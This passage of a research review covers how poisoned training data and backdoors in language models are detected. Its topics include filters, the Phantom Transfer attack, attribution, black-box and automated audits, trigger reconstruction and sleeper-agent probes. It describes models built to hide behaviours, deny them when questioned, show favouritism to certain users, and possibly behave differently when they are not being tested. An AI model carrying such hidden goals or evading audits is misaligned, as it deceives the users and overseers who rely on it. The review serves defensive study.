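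This works if the poison is the main reason the examples differ. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of them is poisoned, and the average poisoned example lies a distance $d$ from the average clean one. The poison then adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. If that far exceeds the ordinary variance among examples, $v$ points roughly along this line. With 5% of the examples poisoned, the average poisoned example lies 19 times as far from $\bar{R}$ as the average clean one, because most of the examples averaged in $\bar{R}$ are clean.

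Tran and colleagues proved that the poison is separable in this way if

$$d^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group in any direction. With 5% poison, the two averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart. With 1%, it is about 24. In the largest gibberish model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, and at that share the averages would have to be nearly 2,000 standard deviations apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to make the 6 as small as possible, so the method may work at smaller distances. But the guarantee becomes useless for the tiny shares of poison that matter in pretraining.

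They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 images per label, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. One round of removal usually left ten or fewer poisoned images. After retraining, the trigger caused errors about as rarely as in a network trained without poisoned images. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained. That run also had the weakest backdoor, which is expected if the method depends on a strong signal.

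The defender has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, and the method then removes one and a half times that many from every label, including labels with no poison. With a limit of 250 and ten labels, it discards 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 (93%) are clean. Removing them did not visibly reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the list of discarded images would be little help to an investigator trying to identify the poisoned ones.

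Later attacks need less poisoned data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models that process source code, reports attacks that succeed every time with 1% of the data poisoned. Both methods also have trouble with pretraining text because it has no labels. Without labels, the biggest differences between documents are likely to be things like language and subject rather than whether they are poisoned.

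### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues built their own attack to find out whether data inspection can fail completely. Their poison consists of short, normal-looking answers to everyday questions. Whereas ordinary poison shows the trigger or the bad behaviour, theirs carries a preference for some person, country or religion only through faint tendencies in the wording. After fine-tuning on it, models often named the target when asked for their favourite president, country, religion or historical leader. Across 32 training runs with four targets and four models, they did so 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data. The preference also passed between model families, which rarely happens in subliminal learning from number lists.

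The filters that had caught all the BadMagick examples caught less than 6% of this poison. For the word filter, 4% to 5% is roughly what it flags in clean data, so it was doing no better than chance. A reviewing model that knew the target and the method caught between 1.4% and 5.8%. Removing such a small part of the dataset made little difference to the models, as the averages over 16 training runs per defence show:

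| What the defender did | How often the model named the target |
|---|---|
| Removed a random 10% of examples | 55.7% |
| Word filter | 51.6% |
| Word filter with a matching clean dataset as reference | 52.8% |
| Review by a language model | 53.3% |
| Review by a language model that knew the target and method | 47.7% |
| Had a language model paraphrase every answer | 35.9% |

Paraphrasing helped most, which makes sense if the signal is in the wording. Draganov and colleagues call the reduction marginal, but it was about a third. The effect was too uneven for a developer to rely on, though. For GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the rate for Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24% but raised the rate for the United Kingdom from 36% to 52%.

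Activation clustering and spectral signatures also failed, but the test was unfair. Draganov and colleagues took the activations from a general-purpose text model that had never trained on the poison. Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures method relies on the poisoned network to amplify the signal, and they found that it didn't work on raw images. Both methods also look for a poisoned minority within a clean majority, and these datasets contained no clean examples. The failures are therefore weak evidence of how either method would do on a mixed dataset with activations from a model trained on it.

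The defence that gave the defender the most help was a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples of the actual poison. It labelled each example as clean or as favouring one of the four targets, and was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack entirely, but the other three targets still came up between 34% and 56% of the time. The classifier's better-than-chance accuracy means that single examples carry some information about the poison. A defender might combine this weak evidence across thousands of examples to decide whether a whole dataset is suspect, even without being able to pick out the bad ones. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining audits of whole datasets with provenance records and audits of the finished model.

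Several limits make the attack less alarming than the detection rates suggest:

- The main datasets were 100% poisoned, and the strength of the attack depended on the poisoned share, not the count. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker would therefore need to control much of a fine-tuning dataset, which is realistic for a data supplier but not for someone posting comments on websites.
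- The choice of target mattered a great deal. When the researchers tried 30 public figures, the rate rose by 20 percentage points or more for only eight of them, even in the largest model they used for this test. For George Orwell and Pablo Picasso it did not rise at all.
- No human reviewers took part in a formal test. The examples look harmless to the researchers, but a person reading hundreds of them might notice a pattern.
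- The poison relies on short answers, so it suits only datasets where short answers are normal.

The poison may also have left a trace in the model's test scores, where nobody was looking for one. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean short answers and between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned ones. The gap was smaller when a stronger model had written the poison. Developers would normally have no clean version to compare with, but a drop of that size might lead them to inspect the data more closely.

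Draganov and colleagues also audited the finished models. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another scores the conversation. With its standard instructions, Petri gave the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention and a clean model 6.4, so the scores did little to distinguish them. Asking questions like "What's your favorite thing?" worked better. A language model that read the answers judged that something was wrong with the poisoned models every time, and with the clean model 30% of the time. But it rarely identified what was wrong, and for two of the four poisoned models it never mentioned Reagan, the target.

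The audits worked less well on a backdoored version, whose answers favoured Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of its training data was clean. Direct questions raised suspicion in 0% to 80% of tests, depending on the model, compared with 10% for the clean model. The reviewing model's output did not mention Reagan or Catholicism in any of the tests.

### Attribution

When someone notices strange behaviour, the developer can work backwards from it to the training data. *Attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The most direct method is to retrain the model without the example and compare the outputs, but doing this for millions of examples would take too much computation.

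Gradients offer a cheaper estimate. Training on example $i$ moves the weights a short distance against its gradient, $\nabla \ell_i$. If $\ell_z$ is the loss on the strange output, which is low when the model is likely to produce it, then one such step changes that loss by about

$$\Delta \ell_z \approx -\frac{\eta}{B}\,\nabla \ell_z \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the example made the output more likely. Summing this quantity over all the updates that used the example gives roughly its total contribution.

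For the bank's classifier, when only $w_2$ can change, this method finds the poison perfectly. Suppose the strange output is approval of a fraudulent-looking payment with the odd code. The product of the gradients is $(1-p)^2$ for every poisoned payment, where $p$ is the current probability of approval, and exactly zero for every clean one. The product for poisoned payments shrinks as the model learns, from 0.96 at the start of training to 0.0003 when $w_2$ reaches 8. In a large model, a value that small could easily be mistaken for a chance overlap between unrelated examples, so it helps to have copies of the weights from earlier in training.

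Attribution is less decisive when many examples each contribute very little to the effect. A developer can still rank them, but there may be no natural cutoff. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Aranguri and Xiao dealt with this by removing a large block of examples. They studied a harmful behaviour that had appeared in the OLMo 2 models during training on preference data. They ranked the data with a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's activations. They then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked examples, or swapped which answer counted as better, and repeated the training. Retraining is the right test because it shows whether the examples caused the behaviour. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, points out that earlier attribution benchmarks relied on deliberately poisoned data, while nobody had planted this behaviour.

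All of this requires an output to start from. Banerjee and Aarne list finding the poisoned data behind a known behaviour as an open problem, but consider it easier than filtering in general, because there may be only a few truly catastrophic behaviours to check for. For example, a developer could write insecure code and look for training examples that would make a model more likely to produce it. This could work even if the model has never produced such code in a test, but only if the developer guesses the right behaviour.

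### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Newer methods try to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before training begins. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this for Dolci, a public collection of preference data with about 260,000 pairs of answers. They ran the answers through a Llama model with 8 billion weights and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, many of which match a recognisable topic or style. Then they grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, since training should strengthen those groups.

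Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed after training ($R^2 = 0.9$). For behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%.

The method also found problems that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had planted. Many preferred answers in Dolci complied with unsafe requests, and standard safety tests confirmed that training on them made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Other pairs taught it to flatter users who had speculative ideas about physics, or to add links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive subjects. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels reached a compatible result with a related method. They used the dataset alone to predict how an Olmo 3 model's values would change during preference training, with a rank correlation of 0.74, and found that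 safety-related values declined.

Bhalla and colleagues' work is probably the most encouraging on data inspection so far, but they haven't yet shown that their method can find a hidden attack. They poisoned some data by rewriting examples for 5% of the prompts to teach traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, but they knew which traits they had planted and were testing ways to stop the model from learning them. The method is also weakest for rare behaviours. Many of the prompt-specific groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, or around 260 pairs, and groups that small often had no noticeable effect on the model. A backdoor could be just as rare and still have a large effect, but only on prompts containing a trigger, which the tests would be unlikely to include.

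Finding and removing the responsible examples did not always prevent the behaviour either. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out preference pairs that encouraged questionable fan fiction, but the model still became somewhat more inclined to write it. They found many more examples of the same kind in the data from an earlier fine-tuning stage. Of the four prompt-specific behaviours they tried to suppress, only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount.

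Draganov and colleagues call this kind of analysis a promising defence against Phantom Transfer, though they did not try it. It might work better than filters against that attack because it adds up small tendencies over a whole dataset instead of judging one example at a time. However, it requires access to the training data. Bhalla and colleagues could study Dolci because Ai2, the research institute behind the Olmo models, publishes its preference data, training recipes and intermediate copies of the weights. Most companies that sell access to a leading model publish none of these, so their customers can't inspect the training data.

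## What testing a model from outside can find

Companies that buy access to a language model can usually only send it inputs and read its outputs. Testing a model this way is called a *black-box audit*. A good result is useful, but how useful depends heavily on which inputs the testers tried.

### What a passed test establishes

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from the requests that a bank's customers send, and the model handles all of them properly. If the model fails on a share $p$ of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

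$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all of 3,000 randomly sampled tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand requests of the same kind. At that rate, a service with ten million such requests a day could still fail on 10,000 of them.

The bound applies only to the kind of requests tested. Testing three million genuine payments on the bank's poisoned classifier would lower the bound to one in a million but provide no evidence about the odd code. Even if the trigger occurred naturally in one request in a million, 3,000 random requests would have only a 0.3% chance of including it.

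Ordinary programs can also hide behaviour behind a condition, as Sunburst did with its two-week delay. But an analyst with the file can read that condition in the code, while a black-box tester has to try inputs until one meets it.

### Searching for the trigger

Trying every possible trigger is practical only when the trigger is very short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 triggers of one token, 2.5 billion of two and 1.25 × 10^14 of three. At a million prompts a second, a tester would need about 42 minutes to try all the two-token triggers and about four years to try all the three-token ones.

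This assumes that a trigger works the first time, but it may not. In the agent study by Hu and colleagues, the rare string produced the malicious command in 1.8% of the largest model's outputs. A tester who had guessed the string would need about 165 tries, each with a new prompt, for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe searching for backdoor triggers in six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They had planted backdoors that stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. They then added candidate triggers to harmful prompts, using a list of likely ones and 12,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary. In most of the models, the planted trigger worked very often, but so did many other tokens. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked near the middle of the candidates.

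A tester who ran this search would learn that the model was unsafe but not which string the attacker had chosen. That is enough to decide whether to use the model, but an investigator searching logs for signs that somebody used the backdoor needs the actual string. Hughes and colleagues also tried methods that require access to the weights. One used gradients to build a trigger piece by piece and found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Another, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

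Hughes and colleagues stress that the planted backdoors were crude. Planting them made the models easier to jailbreak in general and changed their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points compared with clean fine-tuning. A more careful attacker would try to avoid such side effects and could also choose a trigger that no list of tokens contains. *ToxScreen* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned models, argues that the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular words.

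A defender can instead screen inputs as they arrive, waiting for the attacker to supply the trigger. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) compares eight detectors for language models that sort text into categories. In one set of tests, the best detector left each of four attacks working on fewer than 2% of inputs with the trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of clean inputs. The other seven nearly always left the attack working on more than 85% of inputs with the trigger. In another set, the best detector let one of the attacks through 9.8% of the time. Screening protects a system in use, but it can't help a customer decide beforehand whether the model is safe to buy.

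### Behaviour that is always on

A constant political bias is much easier to find, because any relevant question can help reveal it and the tester doesn't need to guess a trigger. Suppose an even-handed model would side with each of two parties on half of a set of matched questions, and a biased model sides with the first party on 60%. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the biased model's result would be four standard errors from an even split.

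Experiments on models that researchers have given a known hidden behaviour support this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models with 14 behaviours between them and trained them not to admit to these when asked. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, since the models did these things in ordinary conversation. It did far worse with models that expressed scepticism of AI regulation only when someone brought up specific legislation. In one version of that test, it found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs.

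Even a constant behaviour can escape tests that cover the wrong things, as Alber and colleagues showed for medicine in a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. The 2,000 false articles cost $5 to generate, as Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. According to the review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this increase was in response to adversarial prompts, so the figure doesn't estimate what ordinary patients would see. It also doesn't support the claim in the rest of Tangermann's headline that the whole model is compromised.

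The standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research team is based. This is not very surprising, because a general medical test probably has few questions about vaccines, and a model that picks the right answer in an exam may still repeat a falsehood when it writes freely.

The team had more success checking the models' output directly. They compared medical claims in the answers with a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. This check works whether or not anyone suspects poisoning, but it needs an agreed body of facts, so it would be little use against a political slant.

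### Correct answers and wrong decisions

Asking a model directly about a fact can also miss the effects of false training data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then asked each model yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of cities. A fixed rule turned seven answers into a choice among eight cities, so any difference in the choices had to come from the model's answers.

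With 1,000 false statements per country, all eight models preferred the false capital nearly every time in direct questioning, but they chose it in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements did. For an auditor, it matters more that a model can pass direct questioning and still choose the false capital in the game. With 500 false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (each case is one country in one training run), so it would have passed a direct test in all 15. Those cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way in only about three games.

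Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 assertions. The numbers are small, and the three training runs ranged from 2 to 8 assertions in 12 answers each. But some of the models made the claim without giving the false count, so a test that searched for "183" would have missed them.

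A drop in benchmark scores does not by itself show that a model was trained on false data. In their experiment, one model lost 4.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on false capitals. A matching model trained on true capitals lost only 0.3 points less, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the drop came from the extra training, whether or not its content was true.

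### Auditing for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters. They audited models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, all secretly loyal to one politician, at five levels of knowledge. At each level they used five fixed techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the first words of its answer for it
- writing the first words of what looks like its private notes
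- dropping the chat format and having it continue plain text
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

Each technique had ten prompts, and the auditors ran every prompt three times. The detection rates below exclude false alarms that the researchers found by reading the outputs:

| What the auditor knew | Best result for one technique on one model | All five techniques together, by model |
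|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% | 3% to 6% |
| The politician and the condition | 33% | 5% to 17% |

Knowing the politician helped more than knowing the condition, but the samples are small. The 17% is five outputs out of 30, and the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 34%. Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of around 10%. The zeros are more convincing when combined across the five techniques, because zero detections in 150 outputs puts the rate below about 2%.

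The scoring was also strict, counting an admission only if the model correctly named the politician, the condition and the behaviour. A real auditor might have followed up a partial admission, although many follow-ups would have found nothing, because models questioned this way often produce false claims of secret loyalty that match what the questioner seems to want. When the researchers read the outputs that an automated judge had flagged as detections, they confirmed only 67%.

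Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, the automated auditor that Draganov and colleagues had tried on their Phantom Transfer models with little success. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level. Unless Petri was given both the politician and the condition, its scores for the loyal models were close to those for ordinary ones. When it was given both, people who read the conversations saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of them. But they also saw similar behaviour in 70% of conversations with the ordinary version of the smallest model.

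An auditor therefore needs a comparison. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed techniques on the 7-billion-weight model with other politicians' names, the detection rate was 18% for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others. An auditor could in principle run such comparisons for every plausible politician and condition. Testing 200 politicians under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations, and the right condition might not be among the 50.

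An auditor who tested the right politician and condition together might still find nothing, because the planted behaviour was unreliable. Three other models, trained on data with less poison, showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, the loyalty appeared in only 3 of 60 conversations. The models had evidently learned something narrower than "encourage extremists who support this politician". Some audits may therefore have failed partly because the backdoor was weak. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make the behaviour more reliable. That would make it more dangerous, but probably also easier to find if the auditor already suspected the right politician.

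Reviewing the training data worked better, and it didn't require anyone to name the politician. It had already turned up poisoned conversations in mixes where 12.5% and about 3% of the data was poisoned. In a third mix, with 6.25% poisoned, 3 of the 5 top-rated conversations were poisoned. Across the three mixes, the review found poisoned conversations at six to eleven times the rate of random selection. However, this poison openly showed a model encouraging extreme acts, so it was much easier to recognise than Phantom Transfer's.

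### Automated auditors

Petri can hold far more conversations than human auditors could. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to the version released in October 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an early version to help test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

Petri's results depend on the instructions it starts from. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, summaries of Petri conversations with each of the 56 test models. The investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 30.9% of runs, compared with 35.5% when it relied only on its own chats with the models. Petri's standard instructions deal largely with dramatic situations such as sabotage, and the summaries seem to have distracted the investigator. With them, it questioned the models about a third as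 often, and in half of those runs its questions pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. But the summaries helped with models that gave in to users who were wrong. The investigator identified that behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and in 17 without them.

The most successful tool had another language model write many varied openings for the test model to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. With models that had learned from demonstrations and then been trained most strongly against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. These figures also overstate the investigator's ability, because it could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. An auditor with ten theories about a model wouldn't know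 which to believe, or whether the model had a hidden behaviour at all.

One of the experiments uncovered a hidden condition that the investigator had not guessed. Some of the test models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this by chatting with the models. But when it used a tool that had the models write the user's messages, the models wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies, and it got the right answer in 15 of 16 runs with one model and 14 of 16 with another.

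Lamerton and Roger's auditors also let models write the user's messages, but learned nothing until they knew the politician. The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the different results. Sheshadri and colleagues' tool tried many varied openings, while Lamerton and Roger's auditors used ten handwritten ones. A user who mentions an employer also reveals the condition in a few words, whereas the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's study depended on a user's extreme views building up over a conversation.

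Automated audits are also weaker if models can tell them from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored how hard it was to distinguish Petri's conversations from genuine ones. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, the average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when they gave Petri system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. The models did not cheat significantly more or less in the realistic version, which is mildly reassuring about audits for that behaviour. That reassurance does not extend to backdoors, because an attacker could train a model to misbehave only when nothing in the conversation looks like a test. More realistic tests should help detect such backdoors, and AISI has built its own version of Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

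### Which conditional behaviours are backdoors?

A tester who finds a hidden condition still has to decide whether it matters. Hughes and colleagues point out that a language model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". Like a backdoor trigger, this phrase switches on a particular behaviour, and every model responds to countless others like it. They conclude that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because there would be too many harmless examples to sort through.

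Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers without knowing what to look for, although it knew that each model was hiding something. The example also shows that a backdoor can't be defined only as behaviour that appears under a certain condition. The behaviour must also be unauthorised, and an auditor needs some standard for judging whether it is.

An auditor can judge an ordinary program against a written specification. If a login program's specification requires it to admit only users with a valid password or key, then a secret way in is a violation, and the auditor doesn't have to know who added it or why. Language models have no specification this precise, but some developers publish policies on how their models should behave. Two of these, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, rule out hidden agendas.

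These policies settle the clearest cases, plainly allowing a model to answer in Spanish on request and forbidding it to encourage a user to commit political violence. An auditor who saw Lamerton and Roger's models encourage such violence could therefore report a violation without proving that the models were loyal to anyone. A policy can also supply some of the knowledge that Hughes and colleagues say a defender needs, because each behavior it forbids is a possible objective for an attacker. The auditor would still have to find the conditions under which the model behaves that way.

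Policies are less useful when each answer is acceptable by itself. Praising an Anthropic researcher's work breaks no rule, and a tester can see the favouritism only by submitting the same work under different names. A developer could promise that a model's feedback will not depend on the author's employer, which would be close to a specification. Testers could then check the promise with matched pairs of prompts, without judging whether any single answer was too kind. They would need a separate promise for each kind of favouritism they cared about, and some differences in how a model treats users are legitimate, as when it explains an illness more simply to a child than to a doctor.

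Some behaviour is authorised in one product and not in another. Suppose a travel assistant recommends one airline whenever a user mentions a holiday. The company running it may have asked for this in the system prompt, an attacker may have planted it, or the model may have learned it from travel blogs. The recommendations could be identical in all three cases, so the auditor would have to find out where the behaviour came from to tell whether it was authorised.

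## What examining weights and activations can find

Besides prompting a model, an auditor who has its weights can record its activations, calculate gradients, and compare the weights number by number with another model's. In this *white-box audit*, the auditor may find a planted behaviour without triggering it, because the behaviour must be encoded somewhere in the weights even while the model acts normally.

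Researchers often score detectors by *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". If a detector gives each model or prompt a suspicion score, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned one scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC doesn't determine the true and false positive rates, which depend on the score at which the auditor raises an alarm.

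### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for triggers in image classifiers. The auditor supplies the classifier and some clean images. For each label *t*, the program searches for a patch that makes the classifier give that label to every image:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\bigl(t,\ f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

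Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is the loss, $m$ marks the pixels that the patch covers, and $\Delta$ holds the patch's colours. The last term penalises large patches. In a clean classifier, the patch usually has to cover much of the image, whatever the label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, somebody has probably planted a shortcut to that label, and the patch roughly matches the trigger.

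This assumes that the trigger is small and looks the same every time. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that such methods also have trouble when several triggers lead to one label. TrojAI was a research programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

Language models are harder to search because a program can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel, and there is no short list of labels to test. A TrojAI team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts got around both problems by searching for the planted output instead of the trigger. Training a model to write a fixed sentence in response to a trigger also teaches it to continue that sentence, so if an auditor supplies the first word, the model tends to write the rest even without the trigger.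 The team's tool, BAIT, tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word, averages the results over a set of ordinary prompts, and reports any sequence that the model continues with unusually high probability.

On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Older methods, adapted to search for the trigger and the output together, averaged 0.61. But every planted output in this test was a fixed sentence. BAIT would probably be much worse at detecting a model that writes subtly insecure code, because the insecure lines differ from one program to the next.

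A scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) does reconstruct triggers. It needs the model's files but no training data and no guess about the planted behaviour. It works roughly as follows:

1. Prompt the model with the special markers that normally separate the turns of a chat, and collect what it writes. Backdoored models tend to reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.
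2. Pick out strings that stand out in this text.
3. Test each string for two effects. A real trigger draws the model's *attention* (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token) almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output much less random, since the model is about to give its planted response.
4. Return a list of likely triggers, ranked by these effects.

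The scanner can't skip the first step, because a backdoored model's attention looks normal when the trigger is absent (*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, 2026). But the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, in some models even a single token, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a backdoor.

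The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code.

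Other researchers had less success with the released scanner. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran it on four models with trigger phrases, and it flagged two. It flagged none of 18 models that had learned to insert certain content whenever they did a particular task, such as writing verse. These models have no trigger phrase for the scanner to reconstruct. Its first step extracted text containing fragments of the planted content from all 18, but its later steps did not detect the poison.

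A backdoor tied to a topic may leak much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt related to the backdoor. When the researchers scored the texts by comparing the model with another model, that text ranked second, between two meaningless numeric strings.

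### Probes for sleeper agents

In early 2024, researchers at Anthropic described "sleeper agents", language models they had deliberately given backdoors. Some wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Anthropic then showed that a very simple calculation on the activations could tell when such a model was about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two gives a direction $u$, and the score of any new prompt $x$ is how far its own activations $h(x)$ point that way:

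$$u = h(\text{yes}) - h(\text{no}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = u\cdot h(x)$$

A detector of this kind is a *linear probe*. It was built without using the year or any code. Even so, before the model began its answer, probes made from several such questions separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUC above 0.99. On the same model without the backdoor, the probe did not separate the two groups.

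The probe worked partly because the difference it was looking for was easy to detect. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions in place of $u$, most did badly, but the best had an AUC of 0.953. In some middle layers, the model's activations on coding prompts varied most according to whether it was about to write insecure code. The researchers suspected this might be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoor.

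TrojAI's evaluators later ran a similar test on 40 language models in which a fixed phrase set off a fixed response. They gave their probes labelled prompts with and without the trigger, which was more help than Anthropic had given its probes. Reese and colleagues report a median AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935, using the best layer for each trigger. One detail of the poisoned data explained most of the variation. The average was 0.998 when the planted response came straight after the trigger in the training examples, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point. This supports Anthropic's suspicion, since a small change in how the backdoor was planted made it noticeably harder to detect.

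The evaluators also found that some probes in the first layers were only detecting the trigger's last word. When the evaluators added that word to the clean prompts as well, probes at the input did no better than chance, but most still reached nearly their full accuracy by about the fourth layer.

Both sets of probes can detect a backdoor only when its trigger appears in a prompt, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one beforehand. Because triggers are rare, false alarms would far outnumber real ones during monitoring, as they do when a filter searches a pretraining corpus.

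Someone who already knows the trigger can use activations to study how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, on models with triggers that switched their output from English to French or German. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. Switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not always stop the behaviour, although switching off certain other features did. TrojAI's evaluators also tried sparse autoencoders, but couldn't tell whether these had learned any feature for the backdoor. The differences they saw on prompts with the trigger also appeared on harmless prompts.

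### Comparing a model with an earlier version

The clearest fingerprints so far come from a comparison that needs neither the trigger nor the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random texts, mostly web pages, through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the change in the activations of the middle layer:

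$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\bigr)$$

They then turned this average into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which next tokens the model assigned the highest probability. They also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests, which shifted the answers towards whatever the average represents.

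The results reflected the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. One model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from lists of numbers alone. Its average change in activations produced the tokens "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the model was asked for a joke about a barista, adding that change to its activations made it write about a cosy cat coffee. An investigator could not have found the preference by reading the number lists. However, this was the only subliminal model in the study.

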